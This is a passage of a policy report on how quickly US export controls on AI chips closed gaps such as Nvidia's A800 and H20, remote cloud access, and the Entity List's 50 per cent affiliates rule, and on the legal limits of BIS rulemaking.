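The second measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's silicon area in square millimetres. BIS counts only silicon made with modern transistor designs. This measure stops a manufacturer from escaping a TPP limit by selling several small chips in place of one large one. The H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres and a density of 19.4. If Nvidia cut the design into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,958 but the same density.

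The October 2023 rule set limits on combinations of the two measures, which Export Compliance Daily reported. The stricter category covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. The quarter-size H100 would therefore need a licence. A second category covers less powerful chips in either of two ranges:

- a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800, with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92
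- a TPP of at least 1,600, with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92

### The A800

Under the earlier October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for China only if it met both of two tests. Its performance had to reach 4,800, on an earlier version of TPP that gives the same figures for these chips, and it had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another, so BIS expected a slow connection to make a chip much less useful for training.

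The A100's transfer rate was exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia cut it to 400, left the chip's processing performance unchanged and sold the result in China as the A800. It later did the same with the H100, which became the H800.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Transfer rate (GB/s) | October 2022 limits | October 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Restricted | Restricted |
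| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | Free | Restricted |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | Restricted | Restricted |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | Free | Restricted |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | Free | Free |

BIS concluded that Nvidia's reduced chips, despite their slower connection, gave Chinese customers "nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to a CSIS report reposted by The Republic of Agora (2025). The 2023 rule therefore dropped the transfer-rate test and added a measure of performance density. The law firm Baker McKenzie attributes this change to concern that buyers would combine many smaller chips to match one restricted chip.

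Nvidia confirmed on 7 November 2022 that it was selling the A800. BIS released the new rule 344 days later, on 17 October 2023, and set its limits to take effect on 17 November. On 23 October the government told Nvidia that the main requirement applied to its chips immediately. The gap therefore took 350 days to close for Nvidia and 375 for everyone else. Because of the early notice, Nvidia lost most of the month it would have had to ship its remaining orders.

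Chinese companies ordered large numbers of chips during that year. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that China's large internet companies had ordered about 100,000 A800s for delivery in 2023, for around $1 billion, and $4 billion worth of chips for 2024.

### The H20

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit the 2023 limits. The second category begins at a TPP of 2,400, or at 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9, so it meets neither condition. Nvidia kept the density low by using the same large piece of silicon as in the H100, with much of the computing capacity disabled.

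The new limits did not cover memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads data from its memory. The H20's bandwidth is 4,000 gigabytes per second, compared with 3,350 for the H100. The H20 is a poor chip for training large models, but its bandwidth makes it quite a good one for running them, because a chip generating text often spends more time fetching the model's parameters from memory than calculating.

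Nvidia was taking orders for the H20 by early February 2024. About 14 months later, on 9 April 2025, the government told the company that it needed a licence to sell the chip in China. The requirement also covered any other Nvidia chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, transfer rate or both combined. BIS had removed its general limit on transfer rates about 17 months earlier, and the new requirement restored a limit for Nvidia. The company told investors to expect charges of up to $5.5 billion for stock it could no longer sell and supplies it had agreed to buy.

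The restriction lasted about three months in practice. In July 2025 Nvidia said the government had assured the company that it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from the licensed sales. BIS could allow these sales without changing a rule because it had kept the power to approve each licence.

Whether the H20 was a gap depends on the rule's purpose. If the purpose was to keep useful AI hardware out of China, H20 sales defeated it. Supporters of the sales argued that the purpose was to keep Chinese developers a few steps behind and dependent on American technology, which selling them a weaker Nvidia chip helps to do. No revision procedure can settle this disagreement, and a government that has not settled it will probably go back and forth, as the US government did.

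### Letting the H200 through

The H200 has the same computing power as the H100, with a TPP of 15,832, but its memory is larger and faster. On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. BIS published a rule allowing these sales, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), 38 days later, on 15 January 2026.

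The H200 still needs a licence for export to China, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now considers applications case by case if the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and the applicant meets certain conditions. BIS named the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of such chips. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, just under the limit.

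BIS justified the change by citing the national security benefits of American leadership in AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* argues that the policy gives China high-end chips it would not otherwise have and leaves exporters and enforcement officers with ambiguous requirements.

A fast procedure can loosen limits as easily as it tightens them. BIS can reverse its own policy in a few weeks, whereas loosening a CFC limit under the Montreal Protocol would take a consensus of the parties or, failing that, at least a two-thirds vote.

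### High-bandwidth memory

High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside a processor and feed it data. The 2023 limits covered finished AI chips but not the stacks on their own, so Chinese companies could buy the stacks from South Korean manufacturers and combine them with processors designed in China.

In August 2024 Reuters reported that Huawei, Baidu and other Chinese companies had been stockpiling high-bandwidth memory since early that year because they expected American restrictions. China accounted for about 30 per cent of Samsung's revenue from this memory in the first half of the year. BIS released its rule on 2 December and published the official text, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), in the Federal Register three days later. Companies had until 31 December to comply with the memory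 limits, which also cover foreign-made stacks if their makers used certain American technology.

BIS closed the gap nearly five months after the Reuters report, which is quick. But the buyers had started months earlier, so the restriction had less effect than it would have had as a surprise. BIS could hardly have kept the plan secret, because the main manufacturers are South Korean and it needed to consult their government.

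### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that cannot buy an H100 can rent one in a data centre in, for example, Malaysia or Singapore. The company sends work to the chip over the internet and receives the results, so no restricted product enters China.

In January 2009, BIS issued an opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its export rules, and it confirmed this view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. BIS had no limits on AI chips for cloud customers to get around until October 2022.

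The Financial Times reported in March 2023 that companies were renting access to AI chips through cloud providers. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes how one of these companies, iFlytek, rented access to A100s this way. iFlytek, a Chinese speech recognition firm, was already on the Entity List, the BIS list of foreign parties to whom exports need a licence.

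Congress and two administrations then tried to deal with it:

- In September 2024 the House of Representatives passed a Remote Access Security Act, but the bill stalled in the Senate, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).
- The Biden administration took limited steps in its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration shelved before it took effect.
- On 12 January 2026 the House passed a revised bill, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*.
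- By August 2026 BIS was preparing a rule of its own, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers*.

BIS filed that rule for public inspection on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips, anywhere in the world, if the supplier knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The rule does not treat cloud computing itself as an export.

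"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP. One H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold is about 758 H100s, or 95 of the eight-chip servers in which Nvidia sells them. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, which puts the threshold at about 333 chips.

A customer just below the limit could train a model on 757 H100s. If it used 16-bit arithmetic and got 40 per cent of the chips' advertised speed, it would perform about 2.6 × 10^22 operations a day and take just over a year to reach 10^25, the EU AI Act's compute threshold. The limit therefore leaves room for research and for running models, but makes it slow to train a leading one.

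### Linked data centres

An operator could evade a limit on each data centre by splitting a customer's chips among several buildings. The rule therefore adds up the computing power of "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as sites whose networks let them pool computing power, shift work between them and keep copies of the same data, so that they run as one.

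The test works best against a large training run, because the chips have to exchange results throughout and the network connecting them would probably make the sites count as linked. It may work less well when a company only wants to run a finished model for its users. The company could rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators and send each user's request to whichever one is free. On the day the rule took effect, Morrison Foerster published advice that operators with several sites should consider separating the computing power they provide to Chinese customers from the rest.

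The rule also addresses some other possible workarounds. It applies to data centres that take on Chinese customers only after receiving their chips, and to American chips inside foreign-made servers, however small their share of the server's value. It also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the government considers to have a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt from this licence requirement if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The data centre limit does not apply to the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

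The gap was still open in early December 2026 for data centres that already had such customers. The rule gives these data centres 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS evidently cannot take back chips it has already allowed to be exported, so its main threat is to refuse the next shipment.

The rule's first effects appeared within weeks. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The firm suggests that Chinese developers may now train models at home and run them abroad, and estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts had reached China. Where exporters shipped those chips without the required licences, the remedy is better enforcement rather than a new rule.

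### Slow to notice or slow to act?

| Gap | First public record | Restriction applies | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 7 November 2022 | 17 November 2023 | 375 days |
| H20 | Early February 2024 | 9 April 2025 (eased in July) | About 14 months |
| High-bandwidth memory | August 2024 | 31 December 2024 | Nearly 5 months |
| Remote access | March 2023 | 19 November 2026 | About 44 months |

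The time taken to detect the gaps explains very little of these delays. Nvidia announced the A800 itself, and anyone could compare its specifications with the rule. Renting was harder to see, but it went unreported for at most about five months, since it became a gap only when the chip limits were introduced in October 2022.

BIS took a year to act on the A800 and spent part of that time designing a better test. It had 43 public comments to consider, and its technical advisers from industry helped develop the new measure. But it could have restricted the A800 in the meantime by writing to Nvidia in November 2022, as it had in August, and revised the general limits afterwards.

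Legal uncertainty is a better excuse for the delay in controlling remote access. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the AI policy think tank IAPS, says that American export controls do not clearly cover chips that a customer rents through the cloud, which was a reason to wait for Congress. BIS eventually acted without a new statute by attaching the licence requirement to the chips rather than to the rental. Unless a court decides that BIS exceeded its powers, the agency could probably have issued much the same rule in 2023.

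Reluctance is the more likely explanation for much of the wait. The Carnegie Endowment reports that industry opposed the bill, as did foreign governments wary of American authority over an international service. The final push also seems to have come from outside the Bureau of Industry and Security, whose *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Shortly before the rule's release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the rule could help the department answer its critics.

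By comparison, when the president wanted the licensing policy for the H200 relaxed, BIS published the change in 38 days. Relaxing a licensing policy is easier than defining a new kind of restricted transaction, but the difference between 38 days and 44 months is far too large for drafting to explain.

### The case for speed and the objections to it

A shipment that leaves during a gap is very hard to reverse, and a chip stays useful for years. Advance notice makes this worse because buyers can stock up before a restriction applies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made this argument in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in response to companies that had wanted more time to prepare for the 2022 rule. It said a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire key chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers. Events involving high-bandwidth memory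 in 2024 suggest that BIS was right to worry. Researchers at the think tank CNAS (2023) concluded more broadly that export controls have to remain a "moving target" because the technology changes so quickly.

Companies have objected to the cost of complying. One told BIS that the 2022 rule affected tens of millions of components, programs and pieces of technology, each of which needed analysis or marking. Others warned that foreign manufacturers would redesign their products to avoid American parts, and that the restrictions had already helped Chinese suppliers. BIS accepted that Chinese companies might try to replace American ones in the market. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* makes a similar point about the bills on remote access, and predicts that they would also limit AI development in the United States.

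Unclear wording can also cost companies sales, since a company that cannot tell whether a rule applies may refuse legitimate orders to be safe. The 2022 rule measured chips in trillions of operations per second but did not define an "operation", and the industry had no standard definition. BIS agreed that this was ambiguous and replaced the measure with TPP. It also agreed that it had restricted some computer technology by mistake, which had created new licence requirements for every country except Canada. The replacement rule also contained some confusion, as BIS wrote in reply to one comment that it was keeping the transfer-rate test, although the new limits do not include one.

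Companies might have pointed out most of these problems in advance if BIS had published a proposal. BIS had consulted its technical advisers, but it took public comments only after it issued the rule. The later rule that closed the A800 gap also corrected the mistakes, which by then had been in force for nearly 13 months. BIS defended this order by saying that an interim final rule let it impose urgent controls and still amend them in response to comments. That is true, but BIS took much longer to amend the controls than to impose them.

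The same problem has recurred with remote access. Comments on the November 2026 rule are due by 19 January 2027, two months after it took effect and four weeks before existing data centres need their licences. Morrison Foerster expects the 12,000,000 limit and the method of adding up linked sites to be among the main subjects of the comments. The firm also calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier data centre deals "contestable", which matters to operators who had relied on the opinions of 2009 and 2014.

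These objections are stronger when BIS has known about a gap for years. If it discovers a new chip on Monday that could ship on Friday, it has a good reason to act first and take comments later. But it had 44 months to ask the public about remote access, and a proposal in 2023 or 2024 would have done little harm, since Chinese companies were already renting the chips. When a government delays for years and then skips consultation because the matter is urgent, the gap stays open in the meantime and the rule still takes effect without prior public comment.

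## Can lists of named companies keep up with subsidiaries and shell companies?

A list of named companies tends to fall behind because a business can register a new subsidiary faster than a government can investigate and list it. For years the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added subsidiaries one by one to its Entity List of restricted foreign parties. On 29 September 2025 it began applying the restrictions automatically to any foreign company at least half owned by listed parties. That rule applied for 42 days before the US government suspended it under a trade deal with China.

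### How a company gets onto the list

The End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the Entity List. Its members come from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. Any of these agencies can propose a company, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, and the committee must vote within 30 days of receiving the proposal unless every member agrees to wait. A majority can add a company, but removing one or changing its entry takes a unanimous vote. An agency that disagrees with the result can appeal to two higher committees and then to the President. The bureau publishes the new entry in the Federal Register.

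The committee needs "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that a company has acted against American security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. The 30 days do not include the work of gathering those facts for each company.

Before the 2025 rule, BIS extended a listing only to parts of the company that were not "legally distinct" from it. The restrictions covered a branch office in the same country but not a separately incorporated subsidiary. Exporters could sell to the subsidiary as they would to any unlisted company unless BIS listed it too.

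Shell companies, which exist mainly on paper, were treated differently from subsidiaries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List FAQs* (2016) warn that an unlisted company probably breaks the law if it acts as a front or shell for a listed one. The gap was therefore limited to subsidiaries that bought goods for themselves, though an exporter could rarely be sure whether a customer was doing so or buying for a listed company. The bureau can also list an address, so that sales to anyone operating there need a licence. This helps when dozens of shell companies share one office in Hong Kong, but they can avoid the restriction by moving.

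SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, shows how much business the old standard left out. BIS listed the company and ten of its subsidiaries in December 2020, and added two more in 2024. In July 2025 The Wire China reported that two of SMIC's largest unlisted subsidiaries, with combined registered capital of $10.5 billion, were established after the 2020 listing. SMIC had incorporated a third, with $5 billion in capital, days before the listing.

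### Huawei and the chips made abroad

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed the telecoms company Huawei on 16 May 2019, it also listed 68 of Huawei's foreign affiliates, in places from Belgium to Vietnam, because it believed that Huawei would otherwise use them to evade the restrictions (*Addition of Entities to the Entity List*, 2019). BIS added 46 more on 19 August.

Huawei got around the listing mainly by designing its own chips and paying manufacturers outside the United States to make them, which did not depend on unlisted subsidiaries. American export rules covered a foreign-made product only if it contained enough controlled American parts or came directly from certain controlled American technology, and many of Huawei's chips met neither test. The Commerce Department complained that Huawei was still commissioning chips this way a year after its listing, as EMSNow's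 *BIS Amends Direct Product Rule To Target Huawei* reported.

BIS responded by widening its foreign direct product rule, which applies American controls to foreign goods made with American technology. The version of 15 May 2020, set out in the Federal Register's *Export Administration Regulations* (2020), required a foreign factory to get a licence to supply Huawei with a chip Huawei had designed if the factory relied on specified American equipment. It also required a licence if Huawei had designed the chip with specified American software. Chips already in production were exempt if they shipped before 14 September.

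The May rule left another gap, because Huawei could still buy ready-made chips that other companies had designed. BIS closed it on 17 August 2020 by dropping the requirement that the chips be Huawei's own designs, and listed 38 more affiliates the same day.

| Step | Date | Days since Huawei's listing |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei and 68 affiliates listed | 16 May 2019 | |
| 46 more affiliates listed | 19 August 2019 | 95 |
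| Rule on chips Huawei designed | 15 May 2020 | 365 |
| Rule extended to other companies' chips | 17 August 2020 | 459 |
| Exemption for chips in production ends | 14 September 2020 | 487 |

Closing the gap for Huawei's own designs took a year, or 16 months counting the exemption. BIS issued the second version of the rule only 94 days after the first, probably because it had already worked out how to apply controls to foreign factories. Both versions still applied only to Huawei and the affiliates BIS had named.

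### The Affiliates Rule

BIS announced the Affiliates Rule on 29 September 2025 and applied it the same day, with comments due a month later. The rule covers any foreign company in which one or more listed parties own at least 50 per cent, directly or indirectly. It also covers a listed company's sales offices in other countries, which previously needed their own entries.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) illustrates how the counting works with an example in which companies A and B are on the list and C and D are not.

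1. A owns 35 per cent of C, and B owns 15 per cent. Together they own 50 per cent, so the restrictions cover C.
2. C owns 50 per cent of D. Because the restrictions cover C, they cover D as well.

If listed owners A and B together hold 50 per cent of C, and C holds 50 per cent of D, BIS treats C as if it were on the list and counts C's whole stake, so D is restricted too. If BIS multiplied the stakes, A and B would have only a 25 per cent interest in D, and D would not be restricted. BIS's method can therefore extend the restrictions down a long chain of companies, even as the listed owners' financial interest shrinks.

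C is also subject to the stricter of its owners' licensing terms. If BIS normally refuses licences for A but considers B's case by case, it will normally refuse them for C, even if A is the smaller shareholder.

### Escaping at 49 per cent

Suppose A sells one per cent of C to an unlisted investor. A and B together now own 49 per cent of C, so C needs no licence, and neither does D, whose only link to the list was through C. A may still choose C's directors and decide what C buys. Jimmy Goodrich, a researcher at the University of California, told Berman and Chen of The Wire China that "in practice 1 percent can mean de facto control", and that many Chinese companies could quickly restructure to avoid the rule.

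BIS anticipated this. It calls a large minority stake or a shared board member a "red flag", which means the exporter must investigate further before selling. But control without half the shares does not bring a company under the rule, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule*. The committee can still list such a company by name, but only through the slow procedure the rule was meant to replace.

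UNIC Capital, an investment firm that finances Chinese chipmaking, is close to the 50 per cent ownership threshold. When The Wire China examined it in July 2025, SMIC owned 49.5 per cent. Another listed company, Wise Road Capital, held 12.6 per cent of UNIC's other main shareholder, Tsinghua Unigroup. The Wire China added Wise Road's indirect share of UNIC to SMIC's stake and put listed ownership at 55.7 per cent. Under the method in BIS's example, however, the restrictions would probably not apply to UNIC. Wise Road's stake is too small to bring Unigroup under them, so Unigroup's shares in UNIC would not count.

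Owners can also hide a stake behind a nominee, who holds shares in their own name for somebody else. If A moves its 35 per cent of C to a nominee, the company register shows only B's 15 per cent. The rule may well still apply, because A is still the real owner of its stake. The exporter is then liable even if it did not know this, although its ignorance can affect the penalty. In practice, C can keep buying until somebody uncovers the arrangement.

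### The Treasury's older rule

The Treasury used a 50 per cent rule for its financial sanctions long before BIS adopted one. BIS based its guidance on a Treasury document of August 2014, which also adds together the stakes of several sanctioned owners. Americans may not do any business with a company covered by the Treasury's rule, and must freeze any of its property that they hold. BIS restricts only goods, software and technology, and an exporter can apply for a licence, but the restrictions continue to apply to these items abroad, including when a foreign distributor resells them.

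For a time, BIS and the Treasury treated subsidiaries of sanctioned owners differently. In March 2024, BIS put its own export restrictions on certain people and companies under Treasury sanctions, but told exporters that the restrictions did not extend to legally distinct subsidiaries. The Treasury's rule already covered those subsidiaries if sanctioned owners held at least half the shares.

BIS chose 50 per cent partly because exporters were already checking for that figure. It asked for comments on whether to adopt a lower threshold, which would catch more companies like UNIC but give exporters a second standard to apply. The Treasury's earlier guidance also makes BIS's delay harder to excuse. That guidance was nearly five years old when BIS described the danger from unlisted affiliates in May 2019, and BIS then took more than six years to copy the approach.

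### How many companies the rule added

In October 2025 WireScreen (2025) counted more than 20,000 Chinese companies newly covered by the rule, compared with roughly 1,300 China-related parties already on the Entity List. That total includes companies that had closed or lost their registration, so the number that can still buy anything is smaller. WireScreen also sells ownership data to exporters, so it has an interest in a large figure. Kharon, which also sells such research, expected the rule to affect thousands of subsidiaries worldwide, including hundreds in the EU and Britain, according to The Sun Malaysia's *US expands export blacklist to include Chinese subsidiaries*.

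BIS forecast only 245 extra licence applications a year, about one for every 80 companies that WireScreen counted. Many of those companies presumably never buy American goods. Sellers may drop others as customers rather than apply for a licence that BIS would probably refuse.

### Suspended twice

China's commerce ministry called the rule "extremely malicious" and promised "necessary measures", KTVZ reported. In October 2025 it announced broad export controls of its own, including on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. The US and Chinese presidents met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of that month. On 1 November the White House confirmed that it would suspend the Affiliates Rule, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*, and China suspended its October controls in return.

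BIS carried out the American side of the bargain with China on 10 November 2025. Its notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspended the rule for a year, with the rule to return automatically on 10 November 2026. The law firm Paul, Weiss' *White House Announces One Year Suspension of Export Controls Affiliates Rule* explains that the suspension applied to affiliates in every country, not only those of Chinese companies. Subsidiaries of listed Russian companies therefore also benefited from the bargain, unless other controls covered them.

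The rule never blocked sales to some affiliates. BIS had issued a temporary licence, valid until late November 2025, for sales to affiliates in partner countries and to many joint ventures with American or allied companies, and the rule was suspended before that licence expired. The text of the rule gave two different expiry dates for the licence, 28 November and 1 December.

The automatic return did not happen. American and Chinese negotiators met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September 2026, and on 5 November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed a second suspension, running until 10 January 2027. In *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026), BIS acknowledged that it had still not considered the public comments on the original rule, although those comments had been due more than a year earlier.

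China took matching steps within days. On 9 November its commerce ministry extended its suspension of export controls on 16 American entities for another two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026) reported the same extension for suspended trade and investment bans on 11 others. Both sets of restrictions dated from April 2025, before the Affiliates Rule existed, so the rule had become one item in a much wider truce. On 24 November the ministry also extended its suspension of some controls on dual-use exports to the United States until 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items* (2026).

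If the rule does return in January 2027, it will have been suspended for 426 days, about ten times as long as it was in force.

### Is automatic coverage worth its costs?

The main burden on exporters is finding out who owns their customers. An exporter could once compare a customer's name with a public list, but no public list shows every company that the Affiliates Rule covers. Ownership records are poor in some countries, and an exporter that knows of a listed shareholder but cannot establish the size of its stake generally has to get a licence. Thea Kendler, who ran export administration at BIS under President Biden, told The Wire China that the government was expecting more investigation than industry was ready for. BIS argued in the rule that companies should already be doing this work to comply with the Treasury's sanctions. That argument is fair for a bank or a large manufacturer,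 but less so for a small exporter with few sanctioned customers.

It is also wasteful for thousands of exporters to investigate the same subsidiaries separately. BIS said it might publish guidance on particular companies or list them by name, which would save much of this effort. The names would help exporters comply, and the ownership test would still cover subsidiaries that BIS had not yet found.

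The rule also automatically covers companies that nobody has accused of wrongdoing. SMIC owns two private schools in Beijing and Shanghai, which the rule would treat much like its chip factories. Matthew Axelrod, a former head of export enforcement at BIS, warned before the rule came out that the security risk may lie in one division of a company and not another. An affiliate can ask the committee for an exclusion, and BIS expected about 35 requests a year. But the committee can grant one only by unanimous vote, so the affiliate has to persuade every agency that it is harmless.

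Emily Kilcrease of CNAS told Berman and Chen that the rule could also have a substantial "chilling effect" on lawful sales. Supporters of strict controls may see this as a benefit, since it discourages sales to companies just below the 50 per cent threshold, but a seller of medical equipment would not.

Retaliation is the hardest drawback to assess. China might have imposed its rare earth controls anyway, and the United States did get them suspended in exchange. On that view the rule was a useful bargaining chip, but it was much less useful for closing a gap, because BIS could lift the restrictions on thousands of companies with one notice. Listing companies by name is slow, but it gives some protection against a quick reversal, because removing a single company takes the agreement of every agency on the committee or a decision higher up.

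The data centre rule of November 2026 applies according to where a customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, rather than a 50 per cent ownership threshold. A company cannot escape that test by selling one per cent of a subsidiary, but the test covers every Chinese customer, whatever its record. An ownership rule is better targeted, which probably makes it the better choice for most goods despite the research it requires. But the suspensions have weakened the ownership rule by giving listed companies 14 months to reduce their stakes to 49 per cent or find nominees before the rule returns.

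## What limits does American law place on fast rulemaking?

American law lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) change export controls without first publishing a proposal, and it gives companies little chance of overturning those changes in court. BIS is limited mainly by the scope of its statute and by politics. An agency revising a domestic ban on AI practices would usually have to move much more slowly because it would be bound by the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 law on how federal agencies make rules.

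### The ordinary process

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) normally requires agencies to propose a rule, take public comment, and publish the final rule 30 days before it takes effect. Agencies usually allow 30 to 60 days for comments, and they must answer the significant ones and explain the final rule.

Anyone the rule harms can then sue. A court can strike the rule down if the agency exceeded its statute, skipped a required step or acted arbitrarily, for example by ignoring important evidence.

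In 2009 GAO, the congressional auditing office, examined 16 rules and found that they took about four years on average from the start of work to final publication. The quickest took about a year and the slowest took nearly 14 years. The sample was small, but even its quickest rule took about as long as BIS needed to restrict Nvidia's A800.

Agencies often use the exceptions for good cause and for military or foreign affairs functions. GAO found in 2012 that agencies had issued about 35 per cent of major rules between 2003 and 2010 without a proposal. Relying on good cause is risky because courts can review whether the agency had it. In November 2020 the agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance programme, changed its payments for certain drugs without a proposal, citing the pandemic. Federal judges blocked the rule within about a month because they doubted that the agency had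 good cause.

### Why export controls are faster

BIS doesn't need to show good cause, because section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts its export control work from several parts of the APA. These include section 553, which covers proposed rules, public comment and delayed effective dates, and sections 701 to 706, which cover judicial review. A company therefore cannot use the APA to argue in court that an export rule is arbitrary.

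The exemption has two exceptions, both for penalties, so an exporter whom BIS wants to fine is still entitled to a hearing. Under an earlier export control statute, too, companies found it far easier to get a court to review an enforcement action than a purely administrative decision, according to the National Academies.

Congress had a good reason to allow this speed, since advance notice lets buyers stock up. But the exemption also covers rules that don't carry that risk. BIS cited it in November 2026 in publishing *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which only prolonged an existing suspension.

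### The slower route in section 1758

The same act contains a slower procedure for "emerging and foundational technologies", which may matter to national security before any control list covers them. Congress created it to settle a dispute over foreign investment, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Gives Industry 30 Days to Provide Comments Regarding Possible Export Controls*. A 2017 bill would have let the committee that screens foreign investment in the United States also review American companies' investments abroad, in case they transferred uncontrolled technology. Congress instead gave the job of controlling such technology to the export control agencies.

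Section 1758, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*, requires a regular process for identifying these technologies that involves the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State. The process must include a public comment period before the government identifies a technology.

On 19 November 2018, BIS first asked for comments on 14 broad fields, including AI. The matter was still pending 21 months later, according to Crowell & Moring's *Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Launches the "Foundational Technologies" Advance Notice* (2020). By then BIS had published a second request, which asked the public how to define foundational technologies and what criteria to use to identify them. In a May 2022 proposal on four marine toxins, BIS stopped sorting technologies into emerging and foundational ones.

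The agency has used section 1758 mostly to adopt controls that Wassenaar Arrangement members had already agreed on. When it restricted AI chips in October 2022, it relied on its general powers and the section 1762 exemption, although AI had been on its list of emerging fields for four years.

The comment requirement can't explain most of this delay, since the first comment period was planned to last only 30 days. A more likely reason is that BIS began with whole fields of research. A control list has to name specific items, such as chips above a certain performance level, and comments on "artificial intelligence" were unlikely to identify any.

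### Is renting a chip an export?

BIS has authority over exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. As of January 2026, it did not treat cloud computing services as exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026). But it warned in 2025 that giving Chinese companies access to chips for training AI models could require a licence if the models might be used for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*.

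The House voted 369 to 22 to pass the *Remote Access Security Act*, which would settle whether the 2018 act covers remote access. The bill would add "remote access" to ten sections of that act. The term would cover a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from another location, but only if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Baker McKenzie infers that the law might not affect every cloud service.

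The Senate sent the House bill, H.R. 2683, to its banking committee, according to PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act*. In June, the advocacy group FDD Action was still urging Congress to pass that bill and a matching Senate bill (*H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act*, 2026).

BIS issued its November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), without waiting for the Senate. In it, BIS calls the licence requirement for supplying the chips "a logical extension of existing controls".

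This reasoning is strongest for new shipments and weaker when a data centre takes on a Chinese customer after receiving its chips, because nothing is shipped at that point. The 2018 act defines an in-country transfer to include a change in an item's end use or end user, so BIS can argue that serving the new customer is such a change. An opponent could reply that Congress would hardly need to write remote access into ten sections if the act already covered it. That would not settle the question, because legislators sometimes pass bills to remove doubt, and courts give little weight to bills that have not become law.

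### What a company can still argue in court

A company can still claim that BIS exceeded its legal authority, but such claims are hard to prove. In July 2020 BIS put Changji Esquel, a textile company in Xinjiang, China, on the Entity List over alleged forced labour. The company sued, arguing that the 2018 act did not allow listings for human rights abuses. In July 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the listing. Because the APA did not apply, the company had to show that BIS had plainly exceeded its powers and broken a clear and specific prohibition in the statute. Under that test BIS can win even if another reading of the law is better.

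Courts can also still hear constitutional claims. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged rules that required a licence to publish encryption software online. A federal appeals panel held in 1999 that the rules unlawfully restrained speech. The court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules in 2000. A licence requirement for publishing a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, could face the same objection. Most companies on the Entity List would struggle to bring such a claim, because foreign organisations operating abroad generally have no rights under the American constitution.

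### The White House and Congress

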